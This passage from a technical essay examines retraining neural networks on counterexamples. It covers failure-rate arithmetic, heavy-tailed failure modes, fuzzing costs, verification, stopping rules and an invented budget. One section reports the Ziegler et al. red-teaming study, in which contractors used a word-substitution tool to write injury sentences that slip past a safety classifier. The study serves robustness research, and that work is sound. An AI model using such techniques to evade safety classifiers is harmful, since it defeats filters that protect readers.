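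In the TaxiNet control, random images beat failure images after one round of added images, but we can't tell from one round whether the order would have reversed later. We also can't assume it would have, because a sampler that keeps returning to the same stretch of runway doesn't provide the variety that Wallace and colleagues credit for their result.

The improvement had limits:

- Part of it depended on the model that the workers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same three sets, it reached 83.1% with ordinary sentences and 85.8% with those written against the updated model. The gap was about half as large as before.
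- It did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, all three final models had about the same accuracy as the model that had not trained on any of the new sentences.
- People still did much better, at 93.2%, although the models had trained on about 700 examples for each paragraph.
- Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. With the same money, the group without a model could have written roughly twice as many sentences. Their curve had already levelled off, so this probably would not have closed the gap, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it.

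Wallace and colleagues ended the experiment after 20 rounds because accuracy on the validation data was beginning to level off. Returns therefore did diminish, but much later than in the other loops. An earlier study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), used a single round. According to Wallace and colleagues, it found that adversarial data improved accuracy only on adversarial test sets. That finding fits the early part of their own accuracy curve.

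In visual question answering, models still failed often. Li and colleagues collected questions over several rounds and found that people without special expertise could easily fool leading models. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of their adversarial questions and tested the models on others. Accuracy rose from 28.7% to 33.1% for one and from 27.4% to 32.9% for the other, still far below the 91% that people scored. Some questions required reading text in the picture, and a model designed for that did best, at 33.5%, so part of the remedy may be a different model instead of more counterexamples.

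### Adversarial training on pixels

Adversarial training runs a small version of the retraining loop at each training step. An attack changes the pixels of the current images to make the network fail, and the network learns from the altered images. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then fell, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Stopping near the peak matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods that researchers had proposed for improving adversarial training. The last network from a retraining loop may likewise not be the best, so it is worth saving intermediate versions and using validation data to choose between them.

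Progress on this problem has been slow even with far more data and computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy under a strong standard attack on CIFAR-10, about three points above the previous best result. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures on which accuracy without an attack is close to 100%. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling, and they estimated a similar limit for people, because some attacked images no longer clearly show the original object. Part of an accuracy ceiling can therefore come from invalid tests, and retraining will not remove that part.

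### Patterns across tasks

Smaller gains in later rounds are common. They appear in the car detector's recall, the person detector, *RePair* and eventually the language experiment.

The number of useful rounds varies too much between systems for one system's number to predict another's. Dalal and Triggs needed one round, while Wallace and colleagues were still making progress after ten. Phan and colleagues used the same method and the same kind of searcher on four systems. On three of them, the search stopped finding counterexamples within ten iterations, but on the fourth it had not done so after 150. The variety of inputs available to the searcher probably matters a great deal. People can keep inventing new sentences, whereas a fixed collection of photographs or a generator with 35 backgrounds offers fewer new kinds of failure. But the tasks, models and starting accuracies also differed,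 so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of input variety.

The effect of retraining on earlier abilities varies too. The car detector lost some accuracy on old counterexamples, and the powertrain network became much more prone to false alarms, while AdaVision's targeted images left accuracy on the original benchmark unchanged. A team can't predict these effects from accuracy on the newest failures, which improved for the car detector and AdaVision, while the powertrain network kept producing new failures at the same rate.

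Accuracy can level off whether a model has few failures left or many. Dalal and Triggs's stronger detector had almost no false alarms left to learn from, while the visual question answering models still failed on more than a third of the questions that people wrote to fool them. Accuracy on a fixed test set does not distinguish these cases, but the effort needed to find the next failure can help.

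## Reading the rising cost of finding failures

A search can keep producing new inputs after the model passes every case in a fixed test set, so the effort needed to find a failure can still be informative when accuracy has levelled off. With random sampling, simple arithmetic converts that effort into a failure rate. With any other search method, the effort also depends on how good the method is at finding failures.

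### From hours to failure rates

Suppose a searcher draws inputs at random and the network fails on a share p of them. The probability that the first counterexample appears on test k is (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, and the average value of k is

1/p.

Halving a network's failure rate therefore doubles the average number of tests needed to find a counterexample, from 100 at a 1% failure rate to 200 at 0.5%.

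The wait for a single counterexample gives a poor estimate of p. When failures are rare, about one wait in ten is shorter than a tenth of the average, and one in twenty is longer than three times the average. The relative error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of counterexamples found, so 100 counterexamples give p to within roughly 10%.

Dreossi and colleagues used uniform random sampling in every cycle of the car-detector experiment, so the relation applies to their search times. The original detector failed on 103 of 10,000 random pictures, or 1.03%. If each search looked for the same number of counterexamples and each test took the same time, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the search time. The table compares the failure rates implied by the search times with the minimum set by the shortfall in recall on the ordinary test pictures.

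| Detector searched | Hours | Implied failure rate | Minimum from ordinary recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 1.03% | 1.57% |
| Chosen in round 1 | 14 | 0.44% | 0.95% |
| Chosen in round 2 | 26 | 0.24% | 0.58% |
| Best of round 3 | over 50, unfinished | under 0.12% | 0.30% |

Every implied rate is below its minimum, and the gap widens after the first row. Chance may explain some of this, since the ordinary test has only 750 pictures and the same ones were used for all the models.

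The assumptions may also be wrong. Constant time per test is plausible because the generator and the detector's architecture did not change, and equal numbers of counterexamples are plausible because each completed cycle trained models with the same four amounts of added data, but the paper confirms neither. If the first search collected 720 counterexamples and the third collected 1,500, the third implied rate would be 0.50% instead of 0.24%, much closer to the rate in the ordinary test. Recording the number of tests and counterexamples in each round would have made these assumptions unnecessary.

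### Equal halvings, shrinking gains

On these figures, the failure rate fell by 0.59 percentage points (57%) in the first round, 0.20 (46%) in the second and at least 0.11 (at least 48%) in the third. As with recall, the absolute gains shrank, but each round removed about half of the remaining failures.

If that pattern continues, search time doubles every round, so each search takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. A team could easily conclude that the loop has stopped working, even though it is working as well as it ever did.

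The pattern also shows how long searches become when failures are rare. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million would take about 13 halvings from the original detector's rate. A single search on the same terms would then last about 62,000 hours, or seven years. Because random tests do not depend on each other, the team could split the work across 1,000 machines and finish in under three days. It could also settle for ten counterexamples, which would take one machine about 860 hours to find, though ten pictures might not improve the detector much.

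At ten pictures a second, a detector that fails on one picture in a million would fail about every 28 hours of driving if failures were independent, so that rate is less impressive than it sounds. Most of these failures would probably do no harm, but the researchers' search for the car detector's failures had become impractical long before failures were this rare.

### A few common failures or many rare ones

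Nothing guarantees that the halvings will continue. Whether they do depends on how the failure rate is divided among failure modes.

Suppose there are N modes, and a random test hits mode i with probability qᵢ. Assume that no input belongs to two modes, and that retraining repairs a mode completely once a test has hit it and changes nothing else. Mode i escapes n tests with probability (1 − qᵢ)^n. If it escapes, it still adds qᵢ to the failure rate. The expected residual failure rate is therefore

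Σ qᵢ · (1 − qᵢ)^n.

Common modes add little to this sum because the tests soon hit them, and extremely rare ones add little because they hardly ever occur. The largest possible contribution comes from a mode with a rate of about 1/n, and it is just under 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. With N modes, the expected residual rate is therefore at most about

N/(en).

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived this bound for faults in ordinary software, with hours of use t in place of the number of tests. Surprisingly, the bound doesn't depend on how often each fault causes a failure, though it does need N, which they suggest estimating independently when the software is released. They checked it on three experimental programs with 31 known faults in total, and most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum.

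The number of modes makes an enormous difference. The table compares two networks that both start with a failure rate of 1%.

| | 10 modes of 0.1% each | 10,000 modes of 0.0001% each |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per failure at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Modes found and repaired in 3,000 tests | 9.5 | 30 |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 0.05% | 0.997% |
| Tests per new failure afterwards | about 2,000 | about 100 |
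| Upper bound N/(en) | 0.12% | over 100%, so useless |

The team with 10,000 rare modes would probably feel more productive, because it finds and repairs three times as many problems and each one still takes only about 100 tests to find. But its network has barely improved, and reducing the failure rate to 0.05% would take about three million tests. The team with ten modes ends up needing 20 times as many tests to find each failure because its network has become 20 times as reliable. With random sampling, then, it is a good sign when failures take more tests to find, and worrying if the number stays flat after many repairs.

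In a batch of 30 failures from the network with ten modes, the same few problems recur, while almost every failure in a batch of 30 from the other network is of a new kind.

Koopman (2018) made this argument for self-driving cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. He imagines a car that drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles.

- If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the car meets each of them about ten times. With luck, engineers fix them all.
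- If there are 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car meets only 1% of them. Fixing these raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

This is the *heavy tail* problem, in which there are so many possible rare events that together they account for a large share of the risk. Bishop and Bloomfield described the extreme case, in which a system has infinitely many infinitely small faults, so testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged.

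Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and his slide on the real-world distribution has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which gives the abstract of his position paper, claims only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing.

A mixture of common and rare modes is probably more realistic than either extreme. Suppose half of a 1% failure rate comes from five modes of 0.1% and the other half from 5,000 modes of 0.0001%. After 3,000 tests, the rate has fallen to 0.52%, and the average number of tests needed to find a failure has risen from 100 to about 190. The common modes are now nearly gone, so the next halving takes about 650,000 more tests, even though the results so far look just like the start of a series of halvings. A plateau can therefore come in the next round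 even after three or four rounds in which failures became harder to find.

The car detector's search times kept rising, which is some evidence against a large pool of very rare failures within the generator's images. They provide little evidence about rare failures on real roads, because the generator leaves out most of the odd things a camera might see there.

### Why each new bug costs more

Software testers have measured the same problem on a much larger scale. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that steadily increasing the number of bugs discovered required exponentially more machines. Each additional bug might, for example, require twice as many machines as the one before.

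Finding known bugs again was easy by comparison. Böhme and Falk estimated that using 512 machines instead of one would cut the time needed to find the same bugs in a set of 25 programs from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. They divided the recorded times by 512 rather than running 512 machines, assuming that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, so the speedup follows more or less from the method. The exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find new bugs, however, reflects how slowly discoveries accumulated in the recorded runs. Real machines would do somewhat worse because sharing takes time.

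They explain the exponential growth in the number of tests needed with the same kind of model as above, in which each bug has its own probability of discovery. In their simulation, these probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many bugs have probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 as between one in a million and one in two million. Each doubling of the number of tests then uncovers roughly the same number of new bugs. The law fails if all bugs are equally likely to be found or if only one exists.

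An exponential cost per new bug sounds hopeless, but it is compatible with steady progress in reliability. Suppose the rates are spread evenly in this way, with k modes in each band whose upper limit is e times its lower limit. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the failure rate after testing for a time t is then

k/t.

Doubling the total amount of testing halves the failure rate, even though it finds only about 0.7k new modes. Modes that are harder to find are rarer, so each one adds less to the failure rate. This holds only until testing has covered the range of rates at which modes actually occur.

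How well iterative improvement works depends on how much of the failure rate comes from modes much rarer than one in n, where n is the number of tests the team can run. When the rates of the failure modes are evenly spread, it works, but the amount of testing required doubles each time the failure rate is halved. It hardly works at all within a billion miles if the failures come from Koopman's 100,000 equally rare surprises. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post that also uses the example of a self-driving car, argues that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement", which seems too strong as a general claim.

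### What retraining does to the model

In the model, each repair removes exactly one failure mode. This is a reasonable simplification when a programmer corrects a faulty line, but retraining changes the whole network, so the result can be better or worse than predicted.

Retraining can do better because one example may repair many related failure modes. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 surprises fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and one example fixes a whole group. A billion test miles would then raise the average distance between surprises to about 2.7 million miles, instead of 1.01 million. This is probably the best reason to expect retraining to do better against a heavy tail than correcting software line by line. It depends on the rare failures sharing causes, which is plausible for unusual lighting but less so for unusual objects.

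Retraining can also do worse. A network may still fail on a picture after training on it, so a mode may need many examples. Bishop and Bloomfield consider software in which a fault must cause d failures before anyone corrects it, and the bound becomes

Nd/(et).

This suggests that the car detector's repairs were far from perfect. The detector chosen in round two had trained on 255 counterexamples from the first search and 750 from the second. At the implied failure rates, finding these took about 195,000 random tests, and the detector still failed on about 0.24% of pictures. The bound allows a rate that high only if Nd is at least about 1,300. The detector may have begun with more than a thousand separate failure modes, but it seems more likely that there were fewer modes and each needed many examples, or that retraining kept creating new ones. The estimate depends on the uncertain implied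 rates, but even a rate half as high would require Nd to be over 600.

Retraining can also introduce new failures. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that faulty corrections make little difference in the long run, because continued testing limits the new fault in the same way as the one it replaced. Their argument works if each correction introduces about one fault and testing then continues for a long time. But each round of retraining changes the network again, so the latest search may be the only one that could have found the failures that round created.

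*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) takes a stricter view of repeated testing and fixing. To show by field testing alone that a fix introduced no new bug, a team must restart the count of test miles after every fix. It must also show that it found and repaired the root cause, which is "no small thing, especially if the fix involves retraining". In the retraining loop, therefore, only tests of the current network count directly towards its failure rate. Earlier rounds tested different networks, though they may explain why the current one is good.

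N also depends on how engineers choose to group a network's failures into modes. They might count shadows as one mode or twenty, whereas a software fault is something specific that they can point to in the code. The model therefore helps explain how the cost can behave, but nobody should present a bound computed from a guessed N as a failure rate.

### Rare failures or a weak searcher

Everything so far assumes random sampling. With a directed searcher, the cost can rise sharply even if most of the failures are still there.

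Suppose a network fails on half of pictures taken in fog and half of those taken in low sun, and each condition makes up 1% of the input space, so the overall failure rate is 1%. An optimiser has learned to run 90% of its tests in fog and only 0.1% in low sun, so about 45% of its tests find a failure. Retraining then eliminates all the fog failures.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
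| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Random sampling, tests per failure | 100 | 200 |
| Optimiser with unchanged habits, tests per failure | 2.2 | 2,000 |

The optimiser now takes about 900 times as long to find a failure as it did before, and ten times as long as random sampling, though the failure rate has only halved. A well-designed optimiser would eventually search elsewhere, but that might take a long time if nothing in its scores pointed towards low sun.

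Repeating the same tests creates a similar illusion. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe it using the "pesticide paradox", an idea from Beizer's 1990 work on software testing. Debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find. The system may still contain bugs that appear when conditions differ very slightly from the tests.

A better searcher can also make failures easy to find again, even if the system hasn't changed. One security researcher told Böhme and Falk that finding new bugs faster takes a better fuzzer, not more copies of the existing one. Another said that better tools can reduce the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, which presents a vendor's view, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which automated testing still finds bugs after a decade.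 The exponential law describes what happens when the searcher stays the same, so it can't be used to predict how many bugs the next kind of searcher will find.

### Human testers against a text classifier

The clearest measurements of the effort needed to find failures before and after retraining come from text, not images. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block sentences in which a character in a story gets hurt. A failure was a sentence that described an injury but that the classifier judged safe. Contractors wrote examples to fool the classifier, and the researchers retrained it on them over three rounds, one of which used automatic paraphrases of earlier examples.

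For the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's injury score. Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time per successful example with and without this tool. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
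| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time both kinds of searcher needed to find a failure, which is good evidence that the classifier became harder to fool in these ways. But the table also shows how much this time depends on the searcher. If the researchers had tested the original classifier without the tool and the final one with it, the time would have risen only from 20 minutes to 26, hiding most of the improvement. A team that upgrades its searcher between rounds should therefore run the new searcher on the old network too.

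The effort needed to find a failure doubled, but the measured failure rate on ordinary text did not fall. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. This does not prove that ordinary reliability stayed the same, since a sample of this size could not reveal a fall from two expected misses to one. The classifiers also used very strict thresholds, blocking about a quarter of harmless snippets, which left little room for improvement. Still, these results do not support inferring that a classifier twice as hard to fool will fail half as often in use, because the contractors trying to fool it were deliberately writing unusual sentences, not sampling ordinary text.

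Some of the remaining difficulty came from the contractors. They tended to submit borderline cases when the classifiers were more robust, such as a sentence that only implied a death. The researchers used the same tool and found more blatant failures involving direct injuries, partly because they tried different strategies. Someone relying only on the contractors would have concluded that the worst failures were gone.

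Ziegler and colleagues also took the examples that fooled the final classifier and tried them on the earlier ones, a check missing from the car-detector experiment. The examples worked nearly as well there, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that retraining had not fixed, rather than new ones it had caused. Adding each type of attack to the training data also made the later, tool-assisted attack harder. This departs from the one-repair-per-mode model in a helpful way, because training on some failures also removes others.

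### Trying a second searcher

To tell whether failures are rare or the searcher is weak, a team can run a second, different searcher on the same unchanged network. Both searches should have a fixed budget. It is better still to run both searchers on the previous network too and compare how much each one's time to find a failure has changed, since one searcher may always be ten times as fast as the other.

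If the effort needed to find a failure rises by a similar factor for both searchers, failures have probably become rarer, at least in the places both can reach. If the usual searcher finds almost nothing and the new one finds failures as easily as before, the usual searcher is stuck or has exhausted the kinds of failures it can find. The team should add the new failures to the training data and stop treating the effort the usual search takes as a sign of progress.

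Random sampling is a good second search method to use alongside an optimiser. It is slow, but it does not favour any part of the input space, and it provides a failure rate over that space. On the retrained TaxiNet, uniform sampling would put about 700 of every 1,000 tests on the 1,400 metres of runway that the cross-entropy sampler almost ignored.

When random sampling was the original method, as with the car detector, a directed searcher is a better second method. Even if it quickly finds 50 failures, the low failure rate from random sampling may still be correct, because the failures may all come from a small group of similar scenes, such as white cars on one forest road. The team needs to examine those scenes, since they could be unimportant or could be common where the system will operate. Error-table and Halton sampling both had about three times the yield of random sampling on the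 original detector, and a few hours of either on the round-three model would have shown whether such groups remained.

The two searchers also have to differ enough that they don't miss the same failures. Two optimisers that follow the same score can get stuck in the same place, and any two searchers that use the same generator will miss failures on images it cannot produce. To find those failures, the second search has to use something like a person with a camera or a large set of road photographs, even though each test will cost far more.

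## Deciding when to stop and what to do instead

Even when a second searcher finds new failures, fixing them may not be worth another round of retraining. Most teams use a simple rule to decide when to stop, and each of these rules can lead them to stop too early or too late.

### Stopping rules in use

Phan and colleagues stopped when their search found no more false negatives. This rule can end the loop too early, because a weak search may miss false negatives that remain. It may also never end the loop. The powertrain search was still finding false negatives after 150 iterations, so something else must have ended that run.

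Another rule is to stop when accuracy on validation data stops rising. *Sequential Hard Mining* (Lafarge and Koelzer, 2025) uses this rule when training networks to find dividing cells in microscope images of tissue. After each round, the training examples that the best network got wrong become more likely to appear in the next round, and those it got right become less likely. The loop creates no new images. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.561 after the first round, 0.813 after the second and 0.818 after the third.

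Lafarge and Koelzer also used the validation images to choose the best network and set its decision thresholds, so the validation scores are probably too high. In a related task, telling normal cell divisions from atypical ones, their network scored 0.846 on the validation images and 0.812 on the challenge organisers' hidden test images, though the hidden images may have been harder. Accuracy can dip and recover, as it did in iTeach's fifth and sixth rounds, so it is safer to wait for two or three rounds without progress before stopping.

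Dreossi and colleagues write that a team can repeat the loop "until the desired accuracy is reached", but they ended their own run because the fourth search had taken more than 50 hours. A time limit is easy to apply, but it depends on the team's patience and hardware. The paper thanks NVIDIA for a single graphics card, and ten such cards could have done the same random search in about five hours. The first round lowered the failure rate implied by the search times by about 0.1 percentage points per hour of search. A fourth round that halved the rate again would have lowered it by about 0.001 percentage points per hour. Even an unfinished random search gives an estimate of the failure rate if the team records how many tests it ran and how many failed.

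In iTeach, the loop runs for as long as the person in the headset notices failures, and Jaykumar P and colleagues say it has "no formal stopping criterion". Searching where the robot will work is an advantage, but people can check only a few scenes, so they can easily miss an uncommon failure.

People may also keep retraining after the errors have stopped mattering much. Fine-tuning more than doubled the model's score on cluttered scenes, but in a separate benchmark the robot's success at picking up and placing objects rose only from 65 to 72 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

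Phan and colleagues describe a test that could provide a better rule, although they used it to check trained classifiers, not to end the loop. The *sequential probability ratio test* draws random inputs until the evidence favours one of two claims, such as a false-negative rate of at most 0.1% or one of at least 0.3%. With a 1% chance of error either way, a network that makes no false negatives passes after about 2,300 inputs. Of the 48 tests they ran, 45 reached a decision within 10,000 inputs. However, if a team repeats the test after each of ten rounds, a network that is never good enough has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least once.

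### When the loop is certain to end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, investigated whether the loop must end if a verifier supplies the counterexamples. They write the task as

minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task, and f is negative when the network violates the requirement on input x. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the loop imposes the requirement only on the counterexamples found so far, finds new weights, and runs the verifier to look for another counterexample. If the verifier finds none, the network meets the requirement everywhere in X.

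| Model | Counterexample supplied | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear requirement | The worst one | Yes |
| Single neuron, linear requirement | The worst one | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | The worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | The worst one | No |
| Any of these | Any one | No |

For a linear model, the worst counterexample always lies at a corner of the input region. The region has finitely many corners, and a corner can't become a counterexample again once the loop has repaired it. The same argument works for a single neuron. In a whole network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move after each repair. Pixel values are bounded, so a camera network falls in the "unknown" row at best.

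The last row has a simple example. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The smallest θ that works is 1. The worst counterexample is x = 1, so a verifier that returns it ends the loop after one repair. A verifier that can return any counterexample might instead return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. If each repair raises θ just enough to fix the newest counterexample, θ never reaches 1/2 and the loop never ends.

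The model fails whenever x is greater than θ. If all values of x are equally likely, its failure rate after successive repairs is 83%, 75%, 70%, 67% and so on, always staying above 50%. Someone watching only the gains would see them shrink towards zero while more than half of all inputs still failed.

### Quick counterexamples and impossible repairs

In practice, arbitrary counterexamples worked well. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for recognising handwritten digits and controlling aircraft, along with some smaller ones. They compared a verifier that stops at the first counterexample with one that always finds the worst. On the digit and aircraft networks, repair usually took fewer rounds with the worst counterexamples, but each took so long to find that repair usually finished sooner with the verifier that stops at the first.

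They also tried starting with a gradient attack, which is about ten times as fast as the quick verifier but can't prove that no counterexamples exist. They ran the verifier only when the attack found nothing. This made repairing the digit network much faster, but the verifier often found more counterexamples, and several more repairs followed. This is direct evidence against stopping when a searcher finds nothing, even on a network small enough to verify.

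Sometimes the loop can't succeed because no repair exists. Boetius and colleagues also tried to repair linear models from a database index so that their errors stayed within a set bound. For such models, it is enough to check the corners of the input region, so they could solve the whole problem at once, without a loop, and find a repair whenever one existed. With an error bound of 100, this method repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing loops. No linear model could meet the bound for the other 28%, so more counterexamples would not have helped. With a looser bound of 150, the method repaired 97%.

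### Why small networks do not settle the matter for cameras

The aircraft networks take only a handful of numbers as input, and the digit images are tiny. Better tools may extend exact verification to much larger networks, and researchers compare such tools every year. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But each tool receives the property it must prove in a standard file format, so however fast the tool is, people still have to define what counts as a car.

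The repair step also differs. Boetius and colleagues assume that each repair fixes every counterexample found so far, which ordinary retraining does not guarantee. Some methods guarantee a repair, but according to *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), they work only for networks built from piecewise linear functions and only for explicit constraints on the output.

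Other tools estimate what share of inputs meets a specification, which is closer to a failure rate. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach from fully connected networks of moderate size to image networks, including cases where stickers or lighting obscure part of a picture. The estimate still covers only the inputs the user specifies, not everything a camera might capture.

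### When the image lacks the answer

Suppose a plane two metres left of the centreline and a plane two metres right of it produce identical images. No network can tell them apart from one image, and if both are equally common, guessing the middle minimises the squared error but is two metres wrong every time. In general, if z is the true position and x the image, the mean squared error of any estimate is at least

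E[Var(z | x)],

the average variance of the true position among cases with the same image. More training images can bring a network closer to this floor, but they can't lower it.

TaxiNet may have this problem at the runway crossing, where the markings are hidden. Weighting the training set towards the crossing reduced the errors there but did not eliminate them, so the images probably contain some useful information, though perhaps not enough.

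Fremont and colleagues suggest repeating the loop, using more data, or trying a more complex network. These could help if the network has not yet learned to use the available clues. If the image doesn't contain enough clues, the plane needs information from elsewhere, such as earlier frames or satellite positioning.

A simulator makes this fairly easy to check. The team can train separate networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 varied crossing images and test each on new ones. If the error levels off well above 1.5 metres, more images probably won't fix the crossing. The team should repeat the test with a larger network, since the first ones may have been too small. People could also try to mark the centreline in the same images.

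### Correcting the output while driving

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, left the perception networks unchanged and altered how a car uses their output. They drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They then trained another network to predict the set of true states that could have produced a given output.

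While the car is driving, the system sends the controller the most dangerous state in this set. If the detector reports a gap of 20 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 23, the car behaves as if the gap were 14. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under certain assumptions, including that the set always contains the true state.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%). Completion times were on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

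Without the correction, none of the three controllers coped with the bad weather. With it, one controller succeeded in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, and the other two succeeded in 12 and 6. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to the predicted set sometimes missing the true state, which it contained in only 91.2% of the test data.

Acting on the most dangerous state makes sense for following distance, because braking a little early usually does no harm. It is riskier for steering, because if the car might be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other. The method might therefore not help TaxiNet at the crossing. Miao and colleagues did not test whether retraining on their 5,000 recordings would have made the car just as safe, so their results don't show that correction is better than another round of retraining.

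### A decision procedure

1. Before the next round, write down the target failure rate, the budget and the smallest improvement worth paying for.
2. Test the current network on fresh random inputs from the operating distribution and sort the failures by cause.
3. Choose a few remedies that suit the pattern of failures and run a small pilot of each.
4. Spend the money on the remedy with the largest expected fall in the failure rate, then test again.
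5. Stop when the network meets the target on a fresh test, or when no remedy promises a large enough improvement. In the second case, the system is not ready for its intended use, so the team should restrict that use or not deploy it.

| Observation | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| One failure mode survives several rounds, even with many varied examples | A second sensor, or avoiding the condition |
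| The network still fails on counterexamples it trained on | A larger model, after checking the labels |
| It handles those but fails on new ones of the same kind | Another round, with more varied examples |
| Random data helps as much as counterexamples | More random data |
| The usual searcher finds little but another finds plenty | The other searcher |
| Real failures involve things the generator can't produce | A wider input space |
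| There are many unrelated rare failures | Broad random data, a runtime monitor or a second sensor |

Phan and colleagues' results show why a pilot with random data is worthwhile. Before any search for counterexamples, increasing the training set from 20,000 to 1 million random samples cut the false-negative rate from 1.28% to 0.33% for the powertrain network and from 0.84% to 0.04% for the helicopter network. But larger training sets made a significant difference for only these two of their six systems. The labels also came from a simulator or formal checker, and random data would be much less attractive if people had to label a million photographs.

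### A worked budget

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has $40,000 to improve a vehicle that uses a camera to stay in its lane. In 10,000 random test drives, perception errors make it leave its lane 100 times. Of these failures, 50 happen at junctions where the lane markings disappear, 20 happen in low sun, and 30 have no obvious common cause. Only 200 of the 10,000 drives include such a junction.

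For each remedy, the team estimates

fall in failures = Σ (failures in mode i × share repaired) − new failures.

The shares come from pilots. Each remedy costs the full $40,000, except for avoiding junctions, which costs almost nothing.

| Remedy | Expected effect per 10,000 drives | Failures left per 10,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Another round | Fixes 5 junction and 10 low-sun failures, causes 3 new ones | 88 |
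| Random data | Fixes 15 failures away from junctions | 85 |
| Wider input space | Fixes 6 failures involving unusual objects | 94 |
| Different searcher, then retraining | Fixes 10 failures with no common cause | 90 |
| Larger model | Fixes 20 failures, mostly away from junctions | 80 |
| Second sensor | Prevents 45 junction failures | 55 |
| Runtime monitor | Stops the vehicle safely before 60 failures, but also stops it needlessly on 200 drives | 40 |
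| Avoiding junctions | Removes 50 failures and 200 drives | 51 |

The last figure is 50 failures in the 9,800 remaining drives. Avoiding junctions is probably the best first step, because it halves the failure rate and leaves the $40,000 for something else. If the team then buys the monitor and it still catches 60% of failures, about 20 remain per 10,000 drives. But if 45 of the 60 failures it caught were at junctions, it would catch only 15 of the remaining 50, leaving about 36 per 10,000. The team should re-estimate how much the other remedies would help after each change.

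Another round of retraining on counterexamples and retraining on random data give similar results. Confirming that 85 is better than 88 would take over 700,000 test drives for each version of the network, so the team might as well choose whichever is easier. The second sensor and the monitor have much larger effects, which a pilot study can detect.

A different mix of failures would change the ranking. If the 100 failures came from thousands of unrelated rare modes, neither avoiding junctions nor repairing a few dozen modes in another round would help much. Random data or a larger model could still help if the rare failures shared features that the network could learn. A monitor or second sensor could help even if nobody had identified the modes, as long as it did not fail in the same situations as the camera. To check this, the team can replay the 100 failures and count how often the second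 sensor is also wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of ordinary drives but in 60 of these 100, it will prevent at most 40 failures, not the 95 expected if its errors were independent of the camera's.

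## What a finished loop supports in a safety case

A team that stops the loop usually has to convince someone else, such as a regulator, that the system is safe enough to use. The team might argue that if the last search was long and found almost nothing, perhaps few failures remain. Dreossi and colleagues made a cautious form of this argument when they saw "increasing assurance" in their search times.

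### The best case for "hard to find, therefore safe"

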